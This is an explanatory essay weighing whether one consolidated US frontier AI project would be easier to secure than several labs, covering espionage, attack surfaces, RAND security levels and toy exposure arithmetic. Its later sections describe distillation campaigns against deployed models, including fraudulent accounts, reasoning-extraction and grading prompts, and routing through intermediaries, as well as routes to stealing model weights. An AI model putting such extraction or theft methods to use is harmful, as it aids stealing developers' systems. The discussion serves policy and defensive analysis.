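# Would One Consolidated Frontier AI Project Be Easier to Defend Than Several Labs?

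## The proposal to merge frontier AI work and the security dispute over it

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its day. The United States has several, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. They compete, and each protects its own models, staff and computers. Since 2024, some researchers, officials and commentators have proposed doing all frontier work in a single project, usually with the government in charge. Consolidation here means merging the existing developers into one project or closing all but one.

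Security is one of the main points of dispute. Supporters hold that one project would be easier to defend against spies and saboteurs than half a dozen companies. Critics answer that it would draw heavier attacks, and that a single failure would lose everything. Nobody has built such a project, so both sides argue from insiders' reports about the labs' present defences, older secret programmes, and general reasoning about attackers.

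### What a lab holds, and who wants it

A trained AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Training a frontier model takes enormous quantities of specialised chips and electricity, but copying the finished weights takes very little of either. Anyone with a copy and enough chips to run it can use the model without paying to train it and outside its developer's control.

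Labs also hold algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished methods for training better models with the same computing power. These methods improve every model a thief trains afterwards, provided he has the chips, whereas stolen weights give him only one model, which becomes outdated as newer ones appear. Labs also have training code to protect, along with their plans for what to build next and when, and the results of their internal tests.

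Much of the public case that foreign states want these things comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study by the consultancy Gladstone AI that draws on more than 100 interviews with lab staff, intelligence professionals, data-centre builders and others. It cites public reports that a Chinese hacking group targeted OpenAI employees with deceptive emails, that a former Google engineer passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, and that Chinese state-backed hackers obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key that opened encrypted data on the company's cloud servers. Harris and Harris also think China has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab, and that other powers probably have too. This judgement should be treated with some caution, because it relies on unnamed sources and Harris and Harris want the government far more involved. Whether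 anyone has already taken a frontier model's weights is a separate question.

National security professionals described how such access might be used. In their scenario, an American lab comes close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all tasks. China notices and copies what it needs to reproduce the work, then sabotages the lab in a deniable way while its own companies finish. The lab's plans would also be worth stealing, since a state that intends to strike at the last minute has to know when that is.

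A project's attack surface is all the systems, people, suppliers and places through which someone could get in, and much of it lies outside the company. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of a major Nvidia customer, who was close to Nvidia's chief executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Much of the industry depends on Nvidia's chips, and merging the labs would not by itself end that dependence.

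### What consolidation would mean in practice

The mildest form of consolidation is an ordinary company merger. The nearest recent example comes from Musk's businesses. SpaceX merged with xAI in early 2026, and by December it was negotiating a merger with Tesla, according to BolNews' *Tesla & SpaceX Megamerger*. Neither deal joins two frontier labs. SpaceX was a rocket company when it acquired xAI, so the number of labs stayed the same.

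A project under direct government control is at the other end of the range. Harris and Harris ask whether the state should nationalise the labs or put them under contract to support its own research. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a route that would need no formal seizure. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas.) The Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires, and control the distribution of the materials, services and facilities those contracts need. A president who used both powers could direct so much computing capacity to one project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies would keep their names and shareholders but lose the means to compete. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows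 this, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

Much of what people call nationalisation would not merge any labs. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, where the government owns the firms, from a "soft" kind that consists of equity stakes and profit-sharing. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, uses the word more broadly, to cover subsidies, procurement, allocation of computing power and national-security vetoes, and concludes that by this definition nationalisation has already begun. These measures may greatly affect who profits and who gives orders, but they change little for a defender, because a government that owns a tenth of each of five labs still has five labs to protect.

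The effect of a merger on security depends on whether it combines the work itself, with one staff, one set of access controls and one body of secrets. Even then, the project could have many sites and many points of entry. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them, so that one organisation does not hold all the benefits. That may be a sensible check on the project's power, but it would also let attackers target outside firms with some connection to the models, and the merger was partly meant to reduce the number of such targets.

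### How the proposal developed

The idea had circulated in Silicon Valley for years before Leopold Aschenbrenner gave it a wide audience. While a researcher at OpenAI, he wrote an internal memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI then fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, which extrapolated the growth of AI capabilities and argued that superintelligence might well arrive before the end of the decade. In Harris and Harris's summary, dramatic demonstrations or accidents would eventually get the attention of the national security agencies, and ideas that seemed outrageous in 2024, from locking down the labs to nationalising the research, would reach the president.

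In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, then formally recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program". The sentence Hastings-Woodhouse quotes is about racing to AGI and acquiring it, so the purpose was speed, and any gain in secrecy would have been a by-product.

The Gladstone study of April 2025 made security central. Harris and Harris wanted new data centres with protection designed in from the start and a parallel counterintelligence effort. One of their interviewees, a former executive of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, said that legislators who knew how compromised a certain lab was would want to shut the whole thing down. He meant that they would move the most sensitive research out of badly penetrated companies, which is close to the purest form of the security argument for consolidation. Harris and Harris are more cautious.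 They warn that a national project would be hard to secure, and many of their recommendations would apply without one.

In 2026 the discussion grew and its subject shifted. Futurism reported that in March, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he did not think this very likely on the current course. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned the industry that it would be nationalised if it took people's office jobs and also refused to work with the military. By June Senator Bernie Sanders was arguing for public ownership of half of each large AI company. Thierer opposed all of this, replying that government control would stifle competition and innovation and endanger free speech.

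The same pattern held in the autumn. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argued that nuclear analogies were steering AI policy off course. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country could not leave in the hands of oligarchs. When TIME asked President Trump about government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. His model was the government's holding of about 9.9 per cent in the chipmaker Intel, which came without a board seat. Most of these people were arguing about power and money, and the nationalisation debate of 2026 contains surprisingly little about theft or sabotage.

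By early December 2026, no company or government had announced a step towards merging frontier labs. The administration had acted on the assumption that the labs would stay separate. On 4 October Trump named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). On 3 December the White House met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic about the voluntary accord they had signed in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. The administration was also discussing a stake in Nvidia, though The Capitalist's *Analyst* relayed a Semafor report that it had made no formal approach.

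The labs' leaders also asked for rules that would apply to several developers. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) describes how the heads of several labs called for limits on the technology within hours of each other on 30 November. Amodei (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief executive in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, assumes "a world with a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists his proposals, which include mandatory risk assessments, independent evaluators inside each company and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor. Altman, whatever he had said in March, also asked for shared limits. SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June and Anthropic in November, which gives any future merger or takeover many more owners to satisfy.

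### The two security claims

Supporters argue that a single project would have less to guard. Several labs have separate security teams and collections of valuable models, and a spy needs to get past only one team. Forethought, which sets out the case for both sides, notes that a single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to secure. The project would also have more to spend on defence than any one lab, and its closeness to the government should bring the highest grade of state protection. Hastings-Woodhouse reports a finding that supports this last argument. The RAND Corporation, a research institute with long experience of defence work, found that keeping model weights from motivated states may be impossible without government help.

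Consolidation might also reduce the incentive to neglect security. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris he guessed that the company's leaders knew their security was poor and had decided to live with it. Nobody would fire them for bad security, he reasoned, but they could lose the race if they slowed down to fix it. His guess was about one company, but the same logic applies to any lab with close rivals. A project with no domestic competitor would escape that part of the pressure, though it would still have to worry about China.

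Critics can accept most of this and still argue that a merger would change what attackers do. Forethought expects that a single project might provoke more serious and earlier attacks, leaving less time to put protection in place. A merger would pool the labs' chips, which would probably produce a stronger model, and gather their secrets in one place. Every foreign intelligence service would also know where to look. But if the labs already know roughly the same things, their combined secrets would be worth little more than one lab's.

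Forethought raises two further doubts. Attack surface grows partly with the number of organisations and partly with the number of people and buildings, so a project larger than all the old labs combined could be more exposed than they were. And a merger is not needed to bring in money and expertise, since the government could provide strong security to several companies or require it of them. Harris and Harris, from the other camp, add that a national project that used existing supply chains would risk building Chinese-made back doors into its own data centres.

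The remaining objection is that a single project has no fallback. If it fails, no other lab can carry on in its place, which makes it what engineers call a single point of failure. This objection rests on reasoning rather than evidence from an actual AI project, and it applies more to sabotage than to theft. A second lab can keep working while the first repairs its systems. It cannot take back a stolen model, although it may have a better one. The objection also assumes that separate labs would not all fail together, which is doubtful where they depend on the same chips and suppliers.

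Forethought calls the net effect on theft unclear, and the authors describe their work as a rough note in which they have limited confidence. They think consolidation probably helps to stop models spreading to many hands, because better defences would shut out the weaker thieves. The merger is less likely to keep the weights from China, which is among the most capable attackers and would have the most reason to try harder. Their tentative view that centralising would be a mistake overall rests on the danger of concentrated power.

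### What an estimate has to contain

Both claims can be true together. One project could be harder to break into and still be the worse bet, if a break-in would do enough extra damage. The expected loss under any arrangement is roughly

*expected loss = P × C*

where P is the chance of at least one damaging breach over some period and C is the average cost if that happens. Consolidation is the safer choice when

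*P(one project) × C(one project) < P(several labs) × C(several labs).*

Suppose, as an invented example, that several labs together face a 30 per cent chance of a damaging breach in a year, and that a breach of the single project would do two and a half times as much harm. To have lower expected harm, the single project would have to keep its own yearly chance of a breach below 12 per cent (30 divided by 2.5). If a breach would do the same harm either way, anything below 30 per cent would be enough.

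P depends on what the arrangement leaves exposed and on how much money, skill and time attackers commit to breaching it. A judgement therefore needs four estimates: what is exposed, how likely a breach is, how much attackers commit, and how much harm a breach would do. These cannot be estimated separately and then multiplied, because a merger that makes the target more valuable also gives attackers a reason to commit more, which pushes P back up.

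## Choosing which arrangements to compare

That inequality compares one project with several labs, but both terms are too vague to quantify. "One project" could mean the present staff of five companies under one management, or a government crash programme several times larger. "Several labs" could mean the companies as they are in 2026, or the same companies under a strict security law. Some of the disagreement about consolidation comes from people comparing different versions of these arrangements.

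### The same date or the same capability

Forethought doubts that merging would reduce theft, partly because the merged project would have a better model and so attract more determined thieves. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected in a comment on an online copy of the note that this compares a more capable merged project with less capable labs at the same point in time. He wrote that most of the risks depend much more on what an AI can do than on the date, so he would compare the two arrangements at roughly the same level of capability. The merged project would reach that level sooner, but thieves would have the same incentive in both cases. Since the merged project would have better defences, Shah concluded that merging should lower the chance of theft. He would separately consider the effects of reaching that level sooner.

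The choice of comparison can change which arrangement looks safer, as some invented figures show. Suppose the merged project has a 20 per cent chance of losing its weights in a year, and the labs together have a 30 per cent chance. In January, losing the merged project's model would do 10 units of harm, and losing the labs' best model would do 5. The expected loss is 2 for the merged project (0.2 × 10) and 1.5 for the labs (0.3 × 5), so the labs look safer. By July the labs have caught up with January's merged model, and a theft from them would also do 10 units of harm. Their expected loss is now 3, which is higher than the merged project's 2 in January, although nobody's defences have changed. To come out ahead in this second comparison, the labs would have to use the extra six months to cut their chance of a theft below 20 per cent.

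Rose Hadshar, who wrote Forethought's note with Tom Davidson, replied that her thinking was probably somewhat confused and that she had not resolved the question. As Shah guessed, she had partly been reasoning that more resources would produce a better model, which would give attackers a stronger incentive to attack. But she doubted that the incentive would stay the same at equal capability, because a government that centralised everything would also be signalling to China how much it thought AGI mattered. Shah accepted that this was plausible, which narrowed their disagreement. At equal capability, the merged project is safer if its defences really are better and merging does not make attackers try much harder.

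A same-date comparison ends before the labs catch up. It also makes whichever arrangement progresses more slowly look more secure, merely because thieves gain less from a weaker model. Nobody knows which arrangement would be slower. Shah guessed that a merger would speed up development but declined to claim it strongly. Other commenters expected bureaucracy to slow the project a great deal, and one thought that a centralised project would be better able to stop and investigate a worrying result.

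Comparing arrangements at equal capability ignores how long each has had to prepare. A project that reaches a dangerous level six months sooner has six months fewer to vet its staff, rebuild its networks and look for back doors. Hadshar raised this with another commenter, who had pointed out that stealing a model does little harm while models are too weak to be dangerous. She agreed that early thefts might matter less for that reason, but she was not very confident that strong security would be ready before the models became dangerous, with or without a merger.

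"Equal capability" is also ambiguous when there are five labs, because it could describe all of them or only the leader. One commenter noted that people who want several projects as a check on concentrated power in effect assume the projects are about equally capable. If they are, a theft from any of them is roughly as bad as a theft from the merged project. If one lab is far ahead, its defences matter most, and the others add less to both the risk and the check on power.

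Shah's rule is the better starting point, with an amendment. The comparison should cover the whole period when a model of a given capability is worth stealing, then adjust for the months of preparation each arrangement gains or loses.

### Whether the merger also brings growth

Merging the labs and greatly increasing their funding are separate decisions, though a government might well make them together. A merger that only reorganises the existing staff and chips plausibly leaves less for attackers to target. A commenter on Forethought's post gave the example of software libraries, the ready-made code on which labs build their systems. Three labs have to check three somewhat different sets, while a single project has to check only one.

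Hadshar considered a different kind of merger, in which a government combines three labs of 100 employees each to beat China and adds far more resources, bringing the project to 1,000 staff. An attacker looking for someone to bribe, threaten or deceive would then have 1,000 candidates instead of 300. She thought this kind of growth was likely because a merger would probably be part of a well-funded national push. Another commenter, who admitted to guessing, suggested that a project with no rivals could also grow without public money, by charging more for its services and paying its researchers less.

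The purpose of the merger matters. Shah pointed out that a government might centralise to make the technology safe, and that such a project would have less reason to hire as fast as it could. Hadshar agreed that this would change things but thought a safety motive much less likely, given how much talk there already was of beating China.

The 700 extra employees should not be attributed to the merger if the government would otherwise have spent the same money on the separate labs, which would have hired people too. The comparison has to start with the same total resources on both sides and treat growth as a separate change. Separate labs duplicate much of each other's work, so if pooling helps at all, a merged project with the same staff and chips will reach a given capability sooner, or reach it on the same date with less staff and fewer chips. An estimate can therefore hold any two of resources,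 capability and date equal, but has to let the third vary. Holding resources and capability equal and letting the date vary fits best with Shah's rule.

### Labs as they are, or labs under a security law

Comparing a merged project with the labs of 2026 credits the merger with all the security gains from government money and expertise. Many of those gains might be possible without a merger. Forethought's best guess is that the American government would be able and willing to secure several projects, since it wants to keep model weights from China. Companies might well meet a very high security standard on their own, because so much money is at stake. Research could also make strong security cheaper, and so easier for several organisations to afford.

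RAND grades the protection of model weights from SL1 to SL5, with each level matched to a class of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced states. Hadshar said in the discussion that she expected the government could bring two to five projects to SL4 and perhaps SL5. This is a personal estimate with no calculation behind it, and the note's own comment on whether the government could secure several projects is "we're not experts here".

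The commenter she was answering did not believe that several projects could come anywhere near the security of one, because the least secure would set the level for all. Hadshar replied that they need not match a single project, as long as each is secure enough given the risk and how much of it people will accept. This is right, but the result still depends on the least secure lab. Another commenter observed that companies differ in how much they care about security and spend on it, whereas a government project would probably do at least as well as the average company. A mandate should narrow those differences, but how far depends on inspection, and Forethought concedes in a footnote that very high standards might be hard to audit.

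Forethought suggests that labs should need a central body's approval to train any significantly more capable model, to prevent a race to the bottom on safety. The same body could partly answer the objection by refusing approval to any lab that had failed its security inspection. That lab would then have nothing new worth stealing, though it would keep its older models and whatever methods its staff knew. The scheme still needs inspectors who can tell whether a lab is secure or only has good paperwork, and a government prepared to stop a rich company in the middle of a race. The voluntary accord of September 2026 contains no such power, so the present situation is much closer to leaving the labs alone.

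One of Forethought's critics argued that regulation this heavy amounts to centralisation, since one body decides who may train what, and when. The reply was that Forethought uses the word only where a single project does all the pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. This narrower definition is more useful for security purposes, because labs under a licensing regime still have separate staffs, networks and copies of valuable models, so an attacker still has several targets.

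A comparison of one merged project with several regulated labs should assume an equally capable government in both cases. Forethought thinks that the gap between good and bad versions of either arrangement is much wider than the gap between the two arrangements, and that good versions of both tend to go together because both need a competent government. An official who could not write and enforce a security standard for five companies would probably struggle to run the most heavily attacked project in the world. Running one organisation might still be the easier job, and an advocate of merging could argue for that directly.

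A demanding standard might also reduce the number of labs to two or three by driving out companies that could not afford it. Later in the same discussion, one defender of Forethought's position still thought two projects were probably better than one overall, but also probably better than six.

### Five arrangements

These choices leave a manageable set of arrangements. Each comparison assumes that the country starts with five frontier labs, that the total number of staff and chips stays constant, and that the arrangements have equal capability.

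| Arrangement | Who trains frontier models | Who is responsible for security | Where the newest weights are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate labs | Five companies | Each company, as it sees fit | With each company |
| Mandated labs | Companies that pass inspection | Each company, to a standard that the government sets and audits | With each company |
| One-site project | One organisation | The project, with state protection | In one place |
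| Multi-site project | One organisation | The project, with state protection | At several data centres |
| Shared pre-training project | One organisation, for pre-training and safety testing only | The project for the original models, the companies for their own products | With the project, unless it hands out copies |

The case for merging applies most fully to the one-site project, which is probably also the hardest to build. The labs' existing chips are spread across many data centres, so the project would have to abandon some of those data centres or wait for a very large new one.

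Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* gives a fairly detailed design for the multi-site project, as a venture of nine founding countries led by the United States. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide the parts among the founders, possibly by secret sharing, which splits a secret so that rebuilding it takes a set number of the pieces. A spy in one government would then gain little from that government's piece. This protects weights in storage, but a data centre that runs the model needs them in usable form. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches for the data centres, which would limit what any one of them could do with the project but give a saboteur more places from which to shut it down. The venture would contract out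 development to "a company or companies". If it hired several that kept their own staff and networks, it would resemble the mandated labs more than a merger.

The shared pre-training project extends the idea of letting outside companies adapt and sell one project's models. In the version a commenter described under Forethought's post, the project would only pre-train models, test them for catastrophic risks, and do any further training those two jobs required. More than five private companies would do the rest, including checking the safety of each use. Only the project could increase the computing power used for pre-training, so the companies would not race each other at that stage.

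Its security depends on where the companies adapt the models, which the proposal doesn't specify. If they work on the project's own servers, the weights stay with one organisation, and outsiders have only a controlled connection to them. If the project sends the companies copies, thieves have more than five extra places to steal the weights from. Forethought elsewhere suggests curbing a dominant developer by making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. Effective computing power accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips. Such sales would also put weights in outside hands, though only those of weaker models. The table assumes that the companies work on the project's servers, because handing out the newest weights would give up most of the security advantage expected from merging.

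## Counting the ways in

Comparing these arrangements requires a list of the ways an attacker could get in, and RAND researchers have compiled two. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and senior people at AI companies, about protecting model weights. According to *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, that work identified 38 distinct methods of attack in nine categories, such as running unauthorised code and compromising existing credentials. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 methods of attack on algorithmic secrets.

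Both lists count kinds of attack. Bribing an engineer is one entry whether a country has 300 AI engineers or 10,000, so a merger would probably not shorten either list, though it could change how many engineers there are to bribe. The table lists what a frontier developer exposes to attack and the main factor that determines how much of each there is.

| Item | How an attacker could use it | What the exposure mainly depends on |
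|---|---|---|
| Staff | Bribe, threaten, deceive or recruit them | Total size |
| Contractors | Corrupt their employees, or get a job with one | Total size |
| Data centres and offices | Enter, bug or damage them | Total size |
| Identity and access systems | Steal or forge a login | Number of projects |
| The developer's own code | Read the methods in it, or alter it | Number of projects |
| Outside software libraries | Plant malicious code that the developer then installs | Partly shared by all labs, partly the number of projects |
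| Chip and equipment suppliers | Tamper with parts before delivery | Shared by all labs |
| Cloud hosts | Break into the host and reach its customers' data | Largely shared by the labs that rent from them |
| Customer access | Pose as a customer and copy what the model can do | How widely the developer sells access |

### What merging removes and what it leaves

Forethought's argument that a merger shrinks the attack surface applies to things that each project needs only one of. Every lab has its own code store, security team, and system for logins and permissions. Each also runs a lot of new software around its models. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), a paper on testing such software, describes servers that run models for users, tools that track experiments and hold passwords, and gateways that pass requests to models. If someone leaves one of those servers without a login check, an intruder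 may be able to copy the model or run their own programs on the server. Three labs must configure three sets of these systems correctly, while a merged project would eventually need only one. Until then, its staff would run the old systems beside the new one and open connections between them, so exposure could well rise before it fell.

Merging the labs would do much less to reduce the security risks that people pose. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human spying and exploiting weaknesses in a developer's personnel and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Employees can also accidentally reveal methods in conference talks or casual conversations. Harris and Harris add that a large fraction of researchers in American frontier labs are Chinese nationals, and that the Chinese state uses people with family or financial ties to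 China, including US citizens, as sources. A merger wouldn't change those ties. A merged project might vet researchers more strictly, but the government could also offer vetting to separate companies.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research suggesting that data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers. A merged project that kept the same buildings would still have this problem unless it also paid to rebuild them.

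All the labs already share the problem of insecure suppliers. Harris and Harris report that American data centres rely on Chinese factories for key components, and that most fabrication and packaging of AI chips happens in Taiwan. They expect that moving this production to the United States would take years, and the International AI Safety Report says that securing hardware supply chains would probably take years. A single large buyer might be better placed to demand inspections, although a government buying for several labs would have the same leverage. The harm that tampered parts could do to a project needs a separate estimate.

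Outside software libraries are harder to classify. The earlier objection to Forethought was that a merged project has only one set of them to check. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that three labs each use 1,000 libraries, of which 800 are common to all three and 200 are used by that lab alone. Together they depend on 800 + (3 × 200) = 1,400 libraries. A merged project that adopted one lab's set would depend on 1,000, leaving 400 fewer to check, which supports the objection.

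The 800 common libraries would remain, and they may well be the more dangerous ones. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the risks that AI brings to critical infrastructure, describes how a single upstream compromise can reach everyone who relies on the same library, service or update channel. With three separate labs, three teams check each common library, and one team might notice what the others missed. Merging the labs would save the cost of the duplicate checks but lose those extra chances to catch a problem.

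### How many people the merger can afford to add

The objection about libraries assumes that the merged project is no larger than the labs it replaces. Hadshar's example, in which three labs of 100 employees become a project of 1,000, does not. Giving each project 50 units of exposure for its own systems and each employee one unit turns the example into arithmetic:

*exposure = (50 × number of projects) + (1 × number of staff)*

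The weights of 50 and 1 are invented. So is the assumption that exposures simply add up, since ways in differ greatly in severity.

| Arrangement | Project exposure | Staff exposure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs of 100 | 150 | 300 | 450 |
| Merged project, same 300 staff | 50 | 300 | 350 |
| Merged project, 400 staff | 50 | 400 | 450 |
| Merged project, 1,000 staff | 50 | 1,000 | 1,050 |

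Merging the three labs removes two sets of systems, worth 100 units of exposure, so the merged project can hire 100 more people, for a total of 400, before it is as exposed as the three labs were. At 1,000 staff, it has more than twice their exposure. For a project of 1,000 to break even, each set of systems would have to add as much exposure as 350 employees, which seems a lot for labs of 100 people.

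The result depends heavily on the size of the labs. With three labs of 3,000 people, the same weights give 9,150 for the labs and 9,050 for a merged project with the same staff, a reduction of about 1 per cent. That probably understates the benefit, since a bigger lab has more systems to secure and the figure of 50 should therefore rise. Still, as labs grow, the number of people matters more relative to the number of projects, unless their internal systems grow just as fast.

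If the separate labs received the same money and grew to 1,000 people between them, they would have 150 + 1,000 = 1,150 units, 100 more than the merged project of the same size. The toy model therefore supports the objection about fixed resources. It also supports Forethought's warning if the 700 new people join because of the merger.

Counting every employee equally is the crudest part of the model, because many of them can't reach anything worth stealing. In 2024 RAND advised the labs to reduce the number of people with authorised access to the weights. If a project of 1,000 gave only a quarter of its staff access to the weights or the important methods, its exposure would be 50 + 250 = 300, below the labs' 450. But if the labs applied the same rule, only 75 of their employees would have that access, and their total would be 150 + 75 = 225.

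Restricting access is easier for weights than for methods. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so a security team has some hope of noticing a copy on its way out, and engineers can use the model through an interface that does not let them read the whole file. A method may be a short idea that an engineer can remember. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore centre their scheme for protecting methods on compartmentation, which means splitting information so that few people know all of it. At the scheme's two highest levels, this involves isolated facilities, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They expect these measures to reshape how an organisation works and think some may need government help. A project without domestic rivals might more readily accept working more slowly under these measures, and this is probably a better security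 argument for merging than having fewer login systems.

The 50 units per project are not fixed either. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. It recommends that the government share classified threat intelligence with labs, help to vet their staff and pay for security measures that no company could justify commercially, and that labs share incident reports. Several of the contributors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security, and some of the recommendations would bring those firms business, but a government would have to provide or organise most of these particular measures. If the measures cut each project's systems from 50 units to 30, the three labs would have 390 units and a merged project of 300 people would have 330. The merger would then save 60 units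 instead of 100, and the break-even point would fall to 360 staff.

### Customers who copy the model

Selling access to a model lets a rival copy some of its abilities without breaking in. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but doing it to a competitor's model can breach the competitor's terms of service.

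Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. DeepSeek's prompts show that a customer can extract more than plain answers. Some asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished response, which produces training data for a reasoning model. Others had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that its grades could guide another model's training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

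Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reported a later, larger case. In a letter of 10 June to two senators, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily match. Some accounts may have been used much more heavily, but the average helps explain why a provider has to look for coordination between accounts as well as excessive use of any one of them.

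These figures come from Anthropic, which has interests in the matter. It wants tighter American controls on chip exports and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them. It is also defending itself against music publishers who accuse it of copying lyrics to train Claude. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. None of this gives much reason to doubt that the traffic occurred, but outsiders cannot check how Anthropic attributed it.

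The American government has since backed the accusation. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said that since at least late 2024 these companies had sent millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok and extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models process), probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also said that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy and considerably shortens the time they need to train a frontier model.

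The dates in the agencies' account call for some caution. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after R1 was already out. The general finding doesn't depend on that list.

The agencies' account of the routes matters most for consolidation. The companies buy access directly and also through cloud providers, services that resell many models, and a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. If a provider blocks one route, the companies' software switches to another. Anthropic found one intermediary running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

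A merged project that sold access would face the same buyers through the same routes. Its one real advantage would be seeing traffic that is now split among the labs. The agencies found that the companies deliberately spread their requests across providers so that no single provider sees the whole campaign. Separate labs can recover part of that advantage by sharing information, and Music Business Worldwide relays a Bloomberg report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to do this for distillation attempts. Anthropic believes antitrust rules currently make such sharing harder than it should be, and Congress could change those rules without merging the labs.

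Other defences don't depend on the number of labs. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies suggest checking customers' identities more closely and varying answers enough to make them poor training data. Providers could also move suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them.

Only refusing to sell, or selling to far fewer people, would close the route. Forethought argues that a project without competitors would have no commercial reason to sell its most advanced systems to keep up, so it could more easily withhold them. Forethought considers this a danger because it leaves everyone else with worse AI, but withholding the systems would also keep them from distillers. Access can be limited without a merger, however. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's advanced models in 2026,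 which limited access worldwide, according to Financial Express' *28.8 mn Claude interactions, 25,000 accounts*.

Distillation also yields less than theft. When the White House accused China of industrial-scale distillation in April 2026, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). An estimate should therefore count distillation separately from breaches, as a steady loss that continues as long as a developer sells access.

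Selling access to a model exposes its weights as well as its answers. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers, and that developing and installing the necessary protection might take about five years. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) similarly says that a model used only internally is probably no easier to steal than a released one, and possibly harder. A merged project could better protect its best model's weights and answers by keeping the model offline, and so could a separate lab.

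### How a count goes wrong

A count of the ways in should reflect what an attacker would get from each one and which attackers could use it. If each of the Alibaba-linked accounts counted as one unit, like an employee in the staff example, they would come to more than fifty times the three labs' total of 450. Yet all of them together could not do what one well-placed engineer with a copy of the weights could. An amateur could charm an employee, but tampering with a chip before delivery probably takes a state. A merger that mostly closes routes used by weaker attackers will do little against China, however many of those routes there are.

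Some counts leave out extra copies of the weights. Merging three labs reduces the number of different models to protect, but it can increase the number of copies of the best one. If each lab runs its best model at two data centres, there are six copies of three models. A merged project that runs one model at ten data centres has ten copies, and a thief needs only one. For this reason, RAND advised labs to keep all copies on a small number of monitored systems. Based on press reports about Meta and the French developer Mistral, RAND judged that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly before mid-2024. The multi-site project in the earlier table is most exposed to this problem, while the one-site project largely avoids it.

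Leaving out suppliers overstates the percentage by which a merger cuts exposure. Suppose the three labs also have 200 units of exposure through the chipmakers, equipment makers and hosts they share. Without the suppliers, a merger that keeps staff constant cuts exposure from 450 to 350, or by 22 per cent. With them, it cuts exposure from 650 to 550, or by 15 per cent.

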